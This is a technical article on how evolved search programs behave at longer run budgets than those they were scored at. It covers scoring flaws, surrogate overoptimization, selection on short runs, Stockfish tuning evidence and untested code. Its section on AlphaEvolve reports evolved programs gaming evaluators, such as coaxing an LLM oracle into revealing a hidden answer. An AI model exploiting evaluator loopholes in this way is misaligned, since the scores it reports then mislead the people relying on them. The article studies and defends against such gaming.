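At each of the 11 points the sine is zero and the function equals 1, so every candidate passes. Halfway between the points the function equals 1 − *a*, which is negative when *a* is greater than 1. The average is 1 − *a*/2, so a larger *a* always gives a better score. If the search starts at *a* = 0 and raises it by 0.001 with each accepted change, the first 1,000 changes produce valid functions and every later one produces an invalid function. A test that stops after 800 changes would therefore not reveal the error. With five times as many changes, the search returns *a* = 4 and an average of −1, which is impossible for a function that is never negative.

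### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon" in their experiments with AlphaEvolve. They attribute it partly to checking global constraints, such as positivity, only at discrete points, and partly to unreliable answers from cheap language models. Several other causes appear in the individual problems they describe.

The first problem the mathematicians tried was an inequality about the overlap between a function and shifted copies of itself. The best possible constant lies between 0.37 and 0.411, and they hoped to find a function that would raise the lower limit. They let the system propose arbitrary functions and calculated the overlap by numerical integration, which samples a function at a limited number of points. Every attempt eventually ended with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and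 received "impossibly high scores". In hindsight, they would restrict the search to bounded step functions with steps of fixed width, because code can calculate their integrals from the step heights.

In another problem, a proven optimum exposed the error. The task was to find the smallest possible density of triangles in a graph for every density of edges. Each evolved program returned 100 weighted graphs. The evaluator plotted them as points, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area scoring better. But the true curve bends so that a straight line between two possible points can pass through combinations of densities that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve placed the points so that the lines cut off as much of this impossible region as they could, which gave an area smaller than the one under the proven curve. Georgiev and colleagues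 replaced the straight lines with limits that no graph can violate. From each point they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, and measured the area below all of them. With this score, the experiment converged to the correct curve.

Tolerances for rounding errors can create similar loopholes. *math discovery at scale* describes a search for polygons in which every vertex has four other vertices at equal distances from it. The first verifier accepted distances that were only approximately equal. A search can exploit such a tolerance by placing vertices almost on top of each other, since their distances to any other vertex are then nearly the same. Georgiev and colleagues blocked this by dividing the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side, so that crowded vertices made the score worse.

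They took a similar precaution in a search for seven infinite cylinders that all touch one another. The usual formula for the distance between two lines divides by a number close to zero when the lines are nearly parallel, which magnifies rounding errors. The evaluator therefore required all the contacts to lie within a cube of side length 100.

An evaluator that calls a language model also has that model's weaknesses. In a guessing game, evolved programs had to identify a hidden function by questioning a cheap model that knew the answer and had been told not to reveal it. Some phrasings made the model repeat the function in its reply. The best programs then became faster at extracting this reply instead of better at working out functions. Restricting the model's answers to "yes" and "no" prevented this, although the model still answered many of the harder questions wrongly.

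Other papers on AlphaEvolve report the same problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* uses the term "meaningless progress" for higher scores without real improvement, such as when a program returns an unexpected data type that the evaluation function scores highly. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, the task was to find a quantity that decreases as a geometric procedure advances. Some early programs used the number of steps already taken, which changes steadily but measures nothing about the geometry.

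A stricter score can make search harder, which is one reason these loopholes exist. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) finds that without a smooth, carefully shaped score, program search tends either to stagnate or to exploit loopholes in the evaluator. For the cylinders, Georgiev and colleagues could have counted exact contacts, but a score based on distances gave faster and better results because it also rewarded near misses. Such a smooth score is a proxy, so someone has to check separately that its best solutions satisfy the original conditions.

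These cases are evidence that search finds errors in scores, but they don't show how the risk grows with the length of one program's run. In most of them, an LLM was rewriting the programs during the search, so the exploits may have come from new code rather than from more candidates. Georgiev and colleagues also don't report how often exploits appeared at different time limits. But an embedded search can exploit a numerical error without an LLM if it reaches a candidate that the scoring code overrates and keeps it.

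### Optimizing a learned model

In engineering and biology, measuring a design can take days of simulation or laboratory work. Researchers often train a surrogate, a model that predicts the measurement from the design, and then search for the design with the best prediction. When they have only a fixed set of past measurements, the task is called offline optimization. According to *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026), the main difficulty is that the data may contain few designs near the best ones, and optimizing the surrogate can push the search into regions where its predictions are unreliable.

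A small example shows how the number of steps matters. Suppose the true value of a design *x* is 10*x* − *x*², which has its maximum of 25 at *x* = 5. All past measurements lie close to *x* = 1, where the curve is nearly straight, and the surrogate is the straight line 8*x* + 1. It is exact at *x* = 1 and almost exact nearby. A search that follows the slope of the surrogate in steps of 0.5 gives these results:

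| Steps | Design *x* | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 25 | 21 |
| 8 | 5 | 41 | 25 |
| 12 | 7 | 57 | 21 |
| 18 | 10 | 81 | 0 |

The predicted value rises at a constant rate, while the true value peaks after eight steps and falls back to zero after 18. An evolved program tested with a limit of eight steps would return the best design, but with a limit of 18 it would return one with a true value of zero and a predicted value almost twice as high.

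*Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review of the field, calls the number of optimization steps a vital setting. It also describes methods that make the surrogate harder to exploit. One runs 50 optimization steps against the surrogate to produce misleading designs, then uses these designs to correct the surrogate during training. Another retrains the surrogate around the point the search has reached, since it is more practical to make a model accurate near one point than everywhere. Both methods change the score, so a program that evolved with the old surrogate needs a new evaluation.

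Optimizing further against an imperfect surrogate doesn't always do harm. *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested gradient ascent on a surrogate, as in the example above, to design DNA sequences that control gene activity. Based on earlier work, the researchers expected adversarial examples, which are designs with high predictions but poor real performance. The surrogate's predictions kept rising, and a gap opened between them and the scores from the oracle, the separate measure that the study used as the truth. But the designs still performed well according to the oracle. The researchers suspect that the distribution of these DNA sequences and the way they split their data explain this result. A growing gap is therefore a reason to measure the true value, but it doesn't by itself prove that the true value has fallen.

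### Deeper game trees and wider beams

In some searches, extra computation also changes how errors combine. A game program that looks ahead estimates the values of the positions at the end of its search and works backwards, assuming both players choose their best moves. Looking further ahead takes more computation and usually improves play, but under some conditions it makes the program's evaluations less accurate, an effect called "game-tree pathology".

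In a hypothetical game, every position offers two moves and is either won or lost for the player whose turn it is. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost otherwise. At the deepest level, 38.2% of positions are lost, independently of one another. The same share is lost at every level above, because the probability that both moves leave the opponent in a won position is 0.618² = 0.382. The program estimates whether each position at the end of its search is won or lost, and gets 0.1% of them wrong at random.

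The program misjudges 0.1% of positions when it applies its estimate directly. One level up, it misjudges a lost position if either of its two estimates is wrong, so the error rate is about 0.2%. A won position has exactly one winning move in 76% of cases, and the program then misses the win if it misjudges that move, so the error rate is about 0.076%. Another level up, the error rate is 2 × 0.076% for lost positions and 0.76 × 0.2% for won ones, or about 0.15% for both. Every two extra levels of search multiply the error rate by 1.53, so a program that looks ten levels ahead misjudges about 0.8% of positions, roughly 8 times as many as with no search.

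These assumptions usually don't hold in real games. Neighbouring positions tend to have similar values, and positions near the end of a game are often easier to judge, so deeper search gives more accurate estimates. But the example shows that an evolved look-ahead search needs testing at the depth it will use in deployment, even if its estimates are accurate on average.

In beam search, a wider beam can expose a flaw in the score that a narrower one misses. Suppose a translation program builds a sentence word by word and scores it by the probability that a language model gives to the complete sentence. The correct translation has ten words, each with a probability of 0.8. The model also gives a probability of 0.12 to ending the sentence before the first word.

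With a beam of one, the program chooses the first word over ending immediately and returns the correct translation, with a score of 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107. A wider beam also keeps the empty translation and returns it because its score is higher, at 0.12. The wider search is better at finding the output with the highest score, but the score is flawed. It multiplies in another probability for every word, so it favours short outputs. Many translation programs counter this by adjusting the score for length.

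### When the score is exact

If the score always equals the true value, longer search has no errors to exploit, and the program replaces its best solution only with a truly better one. Similarly, *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (2025) notes that if a learned surrogate were accurate for every possible design, the only task would be to find its maximum.

Many mathematical searches come close to this ideal because a computer can count exactly. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues looked for finite sets *U* of non-negative integers, including zero, that have many different differences but few different sums. The score was

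1 + log(*D*/*A*) / log(2*M* + 1),

where *D* is the number of differences, *A* the number of sums and *M* the largest element. The set {0, 1, 3} has the seven differences from −3 to 3 and the six sums 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so its score is 1 + log(7/6)/log 7, or about 1.079. The formula requires that *D* is at most 2*M* + 1, which anyone can also check by counting.

AlphaEvolve first found a set of 2,003 integers with a score of 1.1479. When the experiment ran longer, it found a related set of 54,265 integers with a score of 1.1584. Each score is a proven lower bound on the constant under study, so the second set is certainly the better result. The extra computation went to the whole experiment, but the same reasoning applies to running a finished program longer.

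A score can be calculated exactly and still not measure what researchers want to know. In another problem, Georgiev and colleagues wanted to know how small certain sums and products can be as sets of numbers grow without limit. AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better than the expected rate when the numbers were around a billion. The calculation was correct, but the mathematicians concluded that the advantage came from the sets' limited size and would become negligible for larger sets. A longer search at the same size could have produced better scores without any progress on the original question.

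Some scores are inexact but still give a guarantee. Suppose the error is never larger than some amount *c* in either direction. Then the solution *b* of the longer run satisfies

*V*(*b*) ≥ *S*(*b*) − *c* ≥ *S*(*a*) − *c* ≥ *V*(*a*) − 2*c*.

If the score is within *c* of the true value for every candidate the search can reach, the longer run can lose at most 2*c* of true value. This loss is negligible if *c* is a rounding error of 10⁻⁸ and differences of 0.01 matter. A surrogate with an average error of 1% on its test data gives no such bound, because its error on some candidates may be much larger.

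A conservative score, which never overstates the true value, also limits the harm. The true value of the longer run's result is then at least its score, which is at least the shorter run's score. Georgiev and colleagues used such a score in a search for the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. Their code counted only the small cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement. Their best object has a volume of at least 1.81 by this method, and they estimate the actual volume at 1.84. Both numbers exceed their estimates for the two earlier candidates, 1.74 and 1.77.

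### Comparing the score with a stricter measure

For any score without such a guarantee, the user can record a second, stricter measure of the best solution as the budget grows. A stricter measure is usually too slow for the search itself, but it only has to run on a few solutions. When *n* candidates are independent, the *k*-th is the best so far with probability 1/*k*, so the expected number of new best solutions is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, or about 14 for a million candidates. If each check takes a minute, checking these 14 takes about a quarter of an hour. A hill climber improves in small steps and produces many more new best solutions, so its user can check the best solution at a few chosen times instead.

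The experiments of Georgiev and colleagues contain several pairs of a fast and a strict measure:

| Task | Fast measure | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials with small or large values on a circle | values at a set of points | values at more points |
| Last sign change of a function | floating-point arithmetic | slower rational arithmetic |
| Area covered by overlapping triangles | geometry software | random sampling or a dense grid |

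The stricter measure may be the experiment that a learned surrogate replaces or, for a smooth score with penalties, a direct test of every original condition.

The two measures should not share a weakness. In the earlier example of a function checked at 11 points, a second program that checked the same points would confirm every false result. Adding the midpoints would reveal the negative values. Random points would too, and a search cannot adapt to points that change with each check. The program must not use the stricter measure to choose its solutions, or that measure becomes part of the score and the search can exploit its errors too.

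Suppose a program produces the following results:

| Time limit | Score | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| 200 s | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| 400 s | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| 800 s | 13.0 | 6.2 |

Up to 400 seconds, the score overstates the result by a little more each time, but the stricter measure still rises. This matches the normal model, and the extra time is useful as long as the user reports the stricter figure. At 800 seconds, the score jumps and the stricter measure falls sharply, which suggests that the search has found a flaw in the score. The user can examine that solution, fix the score and evaluate the program again. If the program saved its earlier solutions, the one from 400 seconds is still available.

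If the score rises while the stricter measure stays level, the gain from the extra time is only error in the score. If both stay level, the program has stopped improving, and the code may show why. A score beyond a proven limit shows that something is wrong even without a second measure. For a contract algorithm, each row of the table needs a separate run.

The comparison is evidence only for the budgets it covers. With the rare flaw described earlier, both measures would agree in 99% of runs with 1,000 candidates, so the comparison has to extend up to the deployment budget. The number of runs needed at that budget has to be decided when designing the test.

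A stricter measure can also be too weak. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, an evolved function had no violations on a benchmark of 71 cases, and its author conjectured that it would work more generally. He later found a counterexample and extended the benchmark to 100 cases chosen to be difficult, including counterexamples. A new function passed all 100. Whenever a function passed too easily, he added harder cases. He also logged the violations at each stage of a run, which helped him recognize perfect scores that came from weak tests or defects in the scoring.

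## Checking whether the program was selected for short runs

An evolved program can have an exact score and keep improving with extra time but still be a poor choice for a long run, because the evaluator compared it with other programs at only one budget. If the performance profiles of two programs cross above that budget, the evaluator will have kept the one that does worse past the crossing point.

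### Crossing performance profiles

Suppose two programs plan delivery routes and the evaluator measures the length of each route exactly. After *b* seconds, program A's route is (5 + 500/*b*) percent longer than the shortest possible route, and program B's is (1 + 2,000/*b*) percent longer.

| Time limit | Excess length, A | Excess length, B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 s | 10% | 21% |
| 200 s | 7.5% | 11% |
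| 400 s | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| 800 s | 5.6% | 3.5% |
| 10,000 s | 5.1% | 1.2% |

The profiles cross at 375 seconds, where 5 + 500/*b* = 1 + 2,000/*b*. An evaluator with a limit of 100 seconds therefore keeps A. In a run of 10,000 seconds, B would have reached an excess length of 1.2%, compared with about 5% for A. A user who runs only A would see its excess length fall from 10% to about 5% and could see the improvement as a good use of the extra time.

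A's score is correct and its long run beats its short run. A stricter measure would confirm both results, so this problem differs from a search exploiting errors in the score. The user loses quality only in comparison with B, so A's log alone doesn't reveal the loss. Capping A at 100 seconds would make its route 10% too long instead of 5%.

Profiles often cross because one program starts with setup work that makes it faster later. Suppose A examines 1,000 candidates per second from the start, while B takes 80 seconds to build a table and then examines 4,000 per second. After 100 seconds, A has examined 100,000 candidates and B only 80,000. B catches up at about 107 seconds, so an evaluator with a limit slightly longer than that would have ranked B higher. After 10,000 seconds, B has examined about 40 million candidates and A 10 million.

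The loss can also accumulate in an evolutionary loop. The LLM writes new programs from high-scoring ones, so once the loop discards B, it never produces the improvements that would have built on B's code. Someone who raises the time limit after the experiment can choose only among the programs that survived.

### How the time limit changes what a tuner selects

An algorithm configurator, or tuner, searches for good parameter values for another program. It resembles an evolutionary loop that edits only numbers, which makes the effect of its time limit easier to analyse. Hall, Oliveto and Sudholt (2022) studied this effect in *On the Impact of the Performance Metric on Efficient Algorithm Configuration*, using a simple local search on strings of *n* bits. In each iteration, the search flips exactly *k* randomly chosen bits, where *k* is the parameter the tuner sets, and keeps the new string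 unless its score is lower.

On one of their test problems, a variant of a standard function called OneMax, the score is the number of correct bits, and a random starting string has about half its bits wrong. Let *p* be the share of wrong bits in a long string. With *k* = 1, the search gains one correct bit with probability *p*, so its expected gain per iteration is *p*. With *k* = 3, it gains one bit if it flips two wrong bits and one correct bit, and three if it flips three wrong ones. It rejects all other changes, so the expected gain is

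3*p*²(1 − *p*) + 3*p*³ = 3*p*².

For *k* = 5, the same reasoning gives an expected gain of 10*p*³ − 5*p*⁴. When half the bits are wrong, the expected gains for one, three and five flips are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.94. When only a tenth are wrong, they are 0.10, 0.03 and 0.01, because flipping several bits almost always makes some correct ones wrong.

Adding up these gains for a string of 1,000 bits gives approximately the following numbers of wrong bits:

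| Iterations | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 409 | 385 | 374 |
| 1,000 | 184 | 200 | 219 |
| 3,000 | 25 | 91 | 132 |

With a limit of 200 iterations, a tuner that compares scores should choose five flips, the worst of the three choices for a run of 3,000. Hall and colleagues state that such a tuner selects *k* = 5 at limits between 0.02*n* and 0.72*n* iterations and *k* = 1 from 0.975*n* upwards. Based on the gains above, *k* = 3 is slightly better between about 0.48*n* and 0.76*n*, so their upper limit for *k* = 5 may be too high. In both calculations, five flips is best for short runs and one flip is best for long ones.

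The tuner can choose well even if the evaluation budget differs from the deployment budget. On the OneMax variant with 1,000 bits, a search that flips one bit at a time needs about 5,300 iterations to get within two bits of the optimum, which counts as solving the problem. A limit of 975 iterations is enough for the tuner to select this search. The limit only has to lie beyond the last point where the candidates' performance curves cross, but a test at one budget doesn't show where that point is.

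Some problems have no crossing, and on these a short time limit is harmless if there are enough runs. In Ridge*, the second test problem, the search follows a path on which the bits have to become correct in order from left to right. At each point, for a given *k*, the search can move forward by flipping only one particular set of *k* bits. With 100 bits, a search that flips one bit picks the right set with probability 1/100, and one that flips two picks it with probability 1/4,950, so flipping one bit is best at every time limit. The tuner can detect this even with a limit of one iteration if it makes about 1,000 runs per comparison, since flipping one bit succeeds in about ten of them on average and flipping two in about 0.2.

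What the tuner measures also matters. Some tuners compare how long each setting takes to reach the optimum, and assign a fixed penalty to each failed run, often ten times the limit on run length. If no run succeeds, every setting gets the same penalty and the tuner in effect chooses at random. Hall and colleagues prove that this happens for a broad class of searches on *n* bits when the limit is at most (*n* ln *n*)/2 iterations, or about 3,450 for 1,000 bits. An evaluator that records only whether a program reached a target can fail in the same way. Recording the best score reached still distinguishes programs when all of them miss the target, although it may favour those that start quickly.

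The problem also arises with learned optimizers, which are models trained to choose the updates for another model. Training usually scores them over a fixed number of steps, called the training horizon, so it doesn't reward good behaviour after that. Suppose an optimizer contains a disturbance of one millionth that grows by 1% per step. The disturbance is below three millionths after 100 steps but exceeds 400 after 2,000. Training over 100 steps would hardly penalize this optimizer, even though it is useless for a run of 2,000.

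### Chess programs at short and long time limits

Chess programs provide evidence from working software, because their programmers test small changes in thousands of games at different time limits. The versions with and without the change get the same time, and the result of a game is exact. If the changed version wins short games and loses long ones, the better version therefore really does depend on the time limit, and the reversal is not an error in the score.

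In February 2022, a contributor to Stockfish, an open-source chess program, tuned its search settings over a million games, with 20 seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move. The tuning made one pruning rule stricter, so the program skipped more of the moves that looked unpromising. According to his notes in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20220209-1617* (2022), he removed this change by hand because stricter versions of the rule had often passed tests with short games and then failed badly in longer ones. The remaining settings, with two further corrections, passed tests at both lengths, so much of the tuning carried over to longer games.

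Eight days later, the same programmer submitted settings tuned at a very long time control, the chess term for the time each player gets. They allowed many more extensions, which make the program search selected moves more deeply. He continued to longer games after the short test had failed, although Stockfish's changes normally have to pass the short test first. The game counts come from Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20220217-1945* (2022):

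| Time control | Games | Wins | Losses | Elo difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4,968 | 1,194 | 1,398 | −14 |
| Long | 30,000 | 7,966 | 7,676 | +3 |
| Very long | 4,400 | 1,326 | 1,127 | +16 |

Elo is a rating scale for playing strength. The Elo differences here are calculated from the game counts as 400 log₁₀[*s*/(1 − *s*)], where *s* is the share of points won, with half a point for each draw. In the short games *s* was 0.479, which gives a difference of −14.

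The short and very long tests stopped as soon as the evidence was strong enough, which tends to exaggerate the size of a difference. The long match had a fixed length, with a margin of error of 1.8 Elo. The exact sizes of the differences are less certain than the change of sign. Selecting on short games alone would have rejected settings that were better in long ones.

The opposite mistake also occurs. In May 2025, the programmer removed a change that Stockfish had accepted, because it did not seem to help at longer time controls. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250513-1832* (2025) reports two tests of the removal, both in very long games. The version without the change won 51,317 of 198,316 games and lost 50,846 in one test, and won 31,738 of 123,274 and lost 31,283 in the other. By the same arithmetic, removing the change gained about 0.8 and 1.3 Elo. Detecting differences this small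 takes far more runs than most users of an evolved program could make.

Two other Stockfish changes also did worse in short games than in long ones. The first, in January 2025, made a rule for reducing search depth less aggressive. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250112-2025* (2025) reports that it lost 2.9 Elo over 50,000 short games, but Stockfish's developers accepted it for its gains in longer ones. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656* (2025) describes the second, which failed its short test with 27,616 wins and 27,719 losses, then won by about 2.6 Elo in long games and 4.0 in very long ones.

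Where the programmers describe the change, stricter pruning consistently helps in short games, while searching more moves or searching them more deeply helps in long ones. This is probably because a short game leaves little time to check moves that look bad, so the program loses less by skipping them than by examining them. In a long game it has time to check them, and any good move it skips becomes a larger share of its mistakes. An evolved program that discards candidates by a fixed threshold could behave the same way.

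A comment in Stockfish's source code now identifies values whose effect changes with the time available and which were optimized for games with at least 180 seconds per player plus 1.8 seconds per move. That is nine times the starting time used in the million-game tuning and 18 times the extra time per move. In January 2024, a contributor tuned search settings at this longer time control over 152,000 games, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240121-1149* (2024) records. The new settings passed one test at the same time control and another in longer games.

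### Edits that fit a program to its time limit

In Stockfish, people decide which changes to test in longer games, whereas an evolutionary loop usually applies its evaluator's limit to every edit. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied which edits such loops make. Their dataset, EvoTrace, contains 121 runs by four systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) with five LLMs. Each run had 100 iterations, and the runs produced 10,672 programs in total. Six of the 16 tasks were mathematical, such as packing circles, and ten came from heuristic programming contests.

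An LLM sorted the edits into nine overlapping types. In a sample of 200 edits, its labels exactly matched a human's for 74.5%. The most common type was hyperparameter tuning, which changes numbers but not the program's structure. Other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed an outside library, 1.61 times for those that made the code more efficient, and 1.55 times for those that replaced a core part of the algorithm. The figure for libraries is the least certain because it is based on only 104 edits and the LLM's labels were unreliable for this type.

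Tuning edits still contributed to the final programs. Their share of the edits that produced a new best score was 1.32 times their share of all edits. In the mathematical runs, the best program had a median of 1.7 times as many numerical constants as the starting program. Many of these constants, such as cooling rates, restart counts and step limits, can work well for one running time and poorly for another.

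One example from Pelleriti and colleagues shows how closely such constants depend on each other. The program uses simulated annealing to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. An edit changed its search from 35 restarts of 250,000 steps to 25 restarts of 280,000. It also slowed the cooling by raising the factor applied at each step from 0.99992 to 0.99993, with a comment that this compensated for the additional steps. Over each restart, the temperature fell by a factor of about 500 million before the edit and about 300 million after it.

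The new cooling rate therefore suits runs of 280,000 steps. Raising the step limit to 2.8 million without changing the rate would leave the search frozen for at least 90% of each restart. With only a longer time limit, the program would still stop after its 25 restarts, or 7 million steps.

The same edit deleted a final phase that perturbed the solution, and the score rose by 0.067. The edit changed several things at once, so we can't tell from the score how much the deletion contributed. But selecting programs under a fixed evaluation budget favors removing a phase that lowers the score in short runs, even if it would be useful in longer ones.

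An edit can also change a time limit inside the program. Suppose a contest allows two seconds per run, and an edit raises the program's own limit from 1.85 to 1.90 seconds. This gives the program 2.7% more time to search while keeping it below the contest's limit. But if a user later allows the program an hour, it will still stop after 1.90 seconds unless someone changes that line.

Constants like these are easier to fix than a missing algorithm. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from the middle of runs and had an LLM pick up to eight constants in each. A standard tuning method then tried 24 combinations of values per program and improved 22 of the 36. Of 15 tuned programs compared with the best final result of the run each came from, 13 matched or beat it. In the largest gain, the tuned program scored 0.886, while the whole evolutionary run had reached 0.521.

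All these tests used the original evaluator, so they don't show how the constants perform in longer runs. They do suggest that keeping the program's structure and tuning its constants at the deployment budget is a practical repair. At 10,000 seconds per run, 24 trials on one input take about 67 hours if run one after another.

Pelleriti and colleagues also measured how well improvements on the contest problems carried over to hidden tests. The evolutionary loops had access only to public test cases, and the researchers then scored the best programs on the private cases used by the contest organizers. In 9 of 30 combinations of system and problem, the public score rose while the private result fell. In another 9 both improved, and in the remaining 12 the private result did not change. According to the main text, two of the four systems lost private performance on at least 30% of their problems,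 but the appendix counts show three.

Some of these losses were large. On one problem, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve both improved in the public test, but in the private test OpenEvolve gained 1,606 contest rating points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. The private tests used different problem instances but the same running time. They show that a loop can specialize a program to the conditions of its evaluation, and running time is one of those conditions. However, they don't measure how often a longer run reverses the ranking of two programs.

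### Repeated runs and the outer budget

In the chained searches of search mode, each heuristic only has to work well in its own stage, so selecting it on short runs is intentional. *DyACE* (2026) builds a similar arrangement into its outer loop. It evolves heuristics and solutions together, advancing the solutions by five generations for each new generation of heuristics. The methods it is compared with score each heuristic on a full run of 150 generations, with a limit of five minutes. A heuristic taken from a loop like DyACE's and run alone for 150 generations has to handle stages for which the loop may have selected other heuristics.

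Rankings can also change when the extra computation goes into more runs instead of longer ones. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, compared three evolutionary strategies on five tasks. Each strategy made 40 independent runs of 200 iterations per task. On a task called Cloudcast, which plans data transfers at low cost, the expected scores were:

| Strategy | One run | Best of 40 runs |
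|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 0.00150 | 0.00159 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.00133 | 0.00152 |
| EvoX | 0.00119 | 0.00182 |

EvoX ranks last with one run and first with 40. Run length matters too. For EvoX on a scheduling task, Oved and colleagues found that 32 runs of 60 iterations gave the best result, and further iterations added nothing. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) also finds that the best way to divide compute between longer runs and more runs depends on the task.

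A score may rise with the number of runs even when the programs don't improve. On a third task, AdaEvolve's expected score rose from 4,766 with one run to 21,277 with 40, because two of its runs found a flaw in the evaluator. The winning program scheduled only one of 100 transactions. The extra runs did not produce a better scheduler, so this result is an example of a rare scoring flaw.

One method may overtake another at a small budget and then stay ahead. In *SimpleEvol* (2026), the order of the methods on an efficiency measure was less stable at very small budgets, but the paper's own method led on both tasks from 200 evaluations up to the full 820. A test at one budget can't show whether the ranking has settled or will still change.

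All these comparisons concern the outer budget. The same calculation applies when a user runs a finished program many times and keeps the best result. Suppose programs A and B have normally distributed scores, with mean 10 and standard deviation 1 for A, and mean 9 and standard deviation 2 for B. If the evaluator reports mean scores, selection keeps A. But the expected best of 100 runs is 10 + 2.5 × 1 = 12.5 for A and 9 + 2.5 × 2 = 14 for B, and B is already ahead with four runs.

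Repeating the 100-second search therefore avoids untested running times, but A may still be the wrong program to repeat. If the evaluator already runs each program several times, storing every score as well as the mean can show whether A is the wrong choice.

### Checking the program's ancestors

None of these studies ran finished, LLM-evolved heuristics at several multiples of their evaluation budget, so it is unknown how often such programs lose their lead in longer runs, or how much quality is lost when they do. The results from tuning and chess make the effect plausible, but users can't infer from them how often it occurs in evolved programs.

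A user can look for signs of this selection in the edits that produced the program. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the median final program was six edits away from the starting program in mathematical tasks and four in contest problems, few enough to read in an afternoon. Edits are suspicious if they make pruning stricter, remove a phase or a restart rule, shorten the preparation before the search, or tune several constants to one running time.

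The next step is to run the programs from before and after a suspicious edit with the same inputs and seeds at increasing budgets. If the older program is behind at 100 seconds but ahead at 800, the edit helped only in short runs. Checking six edits involves seven programs. If they are interruptible, each needs only one 800-second run, so all seven take about 93 minutes per input and seed.

If the newer program's lead shrinks each time the budget doubles, the older program may overtake it at a budget larger than those tested. In the delivery example, A's lead over B falls from 11 percentage points at 100 seconds to 3.5 at 200. A is still ahead at 200 seconds, but the trend is a reason to test longer runs. When the older program wins, the user can often restore the deleted code or the old constants and keep the other improvements.

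The older program may also depend on a time limit, so the constants in both programs need the same adjustment for the longer run. Otherwise, a badly set cooling rate could make a useful edit look harmful. For heuristics from a chained search, both programs also need the same starting construction.

The experiment's archive may contain other candidates, such as programs from other islands that scored slightly lower and search in a different way. FunSearch periodically wipes its weaker islands, so these programs survive only if someone saves them during the run. The check also can't find better programs that the loop never wrote because it had discarded the code they would have built on. Looking for those requires a new evolutionary run with a longer evaluation budget.

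## Finding code and faults that only long runs reach

Selection can shape only the code that the evaluator runs. If a branch starts after 60 seconds and every evaluation ends at 50, the branch doesn't affect the score, so a version in which it crashes is as likely to survive as one in which it works. Other faults are in code that runs in every test but cause damage only after hours.

### Code that no evaluation ran

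This local search has two lines, A and B, that a 50-second evaluation never reaches:

```python
def search(x, limit):
    start, best, seen = clock(), x, {x: score(x)}
    while clock() - start < limit:
        if clock() - start > 60:
            x = shake(best)              # A
        y = random_neighbour(x)
        if y not in seen:
            if len(seen) == 1_000_000:
                del seen[best]           # B
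            seen[y] = score(y)
        if seen[y] >= score(x):
            x = y
        if score(x) > score(best):
            best = x
    return best
```

Line A seems meant to get the search out of a dead end by altering the best solution at random and letting the search climb again from there. But its condition stays true after 60 seconds, so the program returns to an altered copy in every iteration and never takes more than one step from that copy.

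Line B makes room in a full table by deleting the entry for the best solution. At 8,000 new candidates per second, the table fills after 125 seconds. The first deletion normally works, but when the next new candidate arrives, the entry is usually already gone. Python then stops the program with an error, so a user who allows 1,000 seconds gets no result.

In a 50-second evaluation, the program would score the same without either line. An LLM can rewrite these lines at any point in the experiment, and the edit survives if the rest of the program scores well.

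Tests miss many changes even in code they run. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly deleted, copied and swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, mutating only code that at least one test ran. On average, 36.8% of these mutations changed no test result. In code that no test runs, the share is 100%, as long as the program still compiles. Some of these changes are useful. When Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs, mutations that passed the available tests happened to repair a bug in eight of them, but selection does not favour such repairs over new faults.

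It can also remove code that a program needs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined GenProg, which repairs programs by genetic programming and accepts a repair when all tests pass. Of 110 repairs that actually passed, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program, often a part with few tests. Some deleted critical checks. When the researchers added tests that exposed the wrong repairs, GenProg found no repairs at all. In the same way, a search program can easily lose the code that limits a table's size or removes temporary files.

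More recent evidence comes from LLM-written GPU kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. The usual test compares a kernel's output with a reference on a few inputs. Shah (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, audited 2,638 kernels that a public system had already accepted as correct. Of these, 1,487 passed the usual test but failed a stricter verifier, and 14 did the reverse. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted typical LLM errors in nine kernels and exposed all nine by varying the inputs, which the usual test keeps at one fixed size. Both studies show how much wrong code can pass a test under narrow conditions, but they varied the inputs and not the running time, so they give no failure rate for longer runs.

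### Comparing the lines that run

A coverage tool records which lines of a program run. To find untested code, the user runs the program once at the evaluation budget and once at the deployment budget, with the same input and seed, and reviews the list of lines that ran in only one of them. For the program above, the list would contain A and B. If the longer run continues the shorter one, a single long run is enough, provided the tool records when each line first ran.

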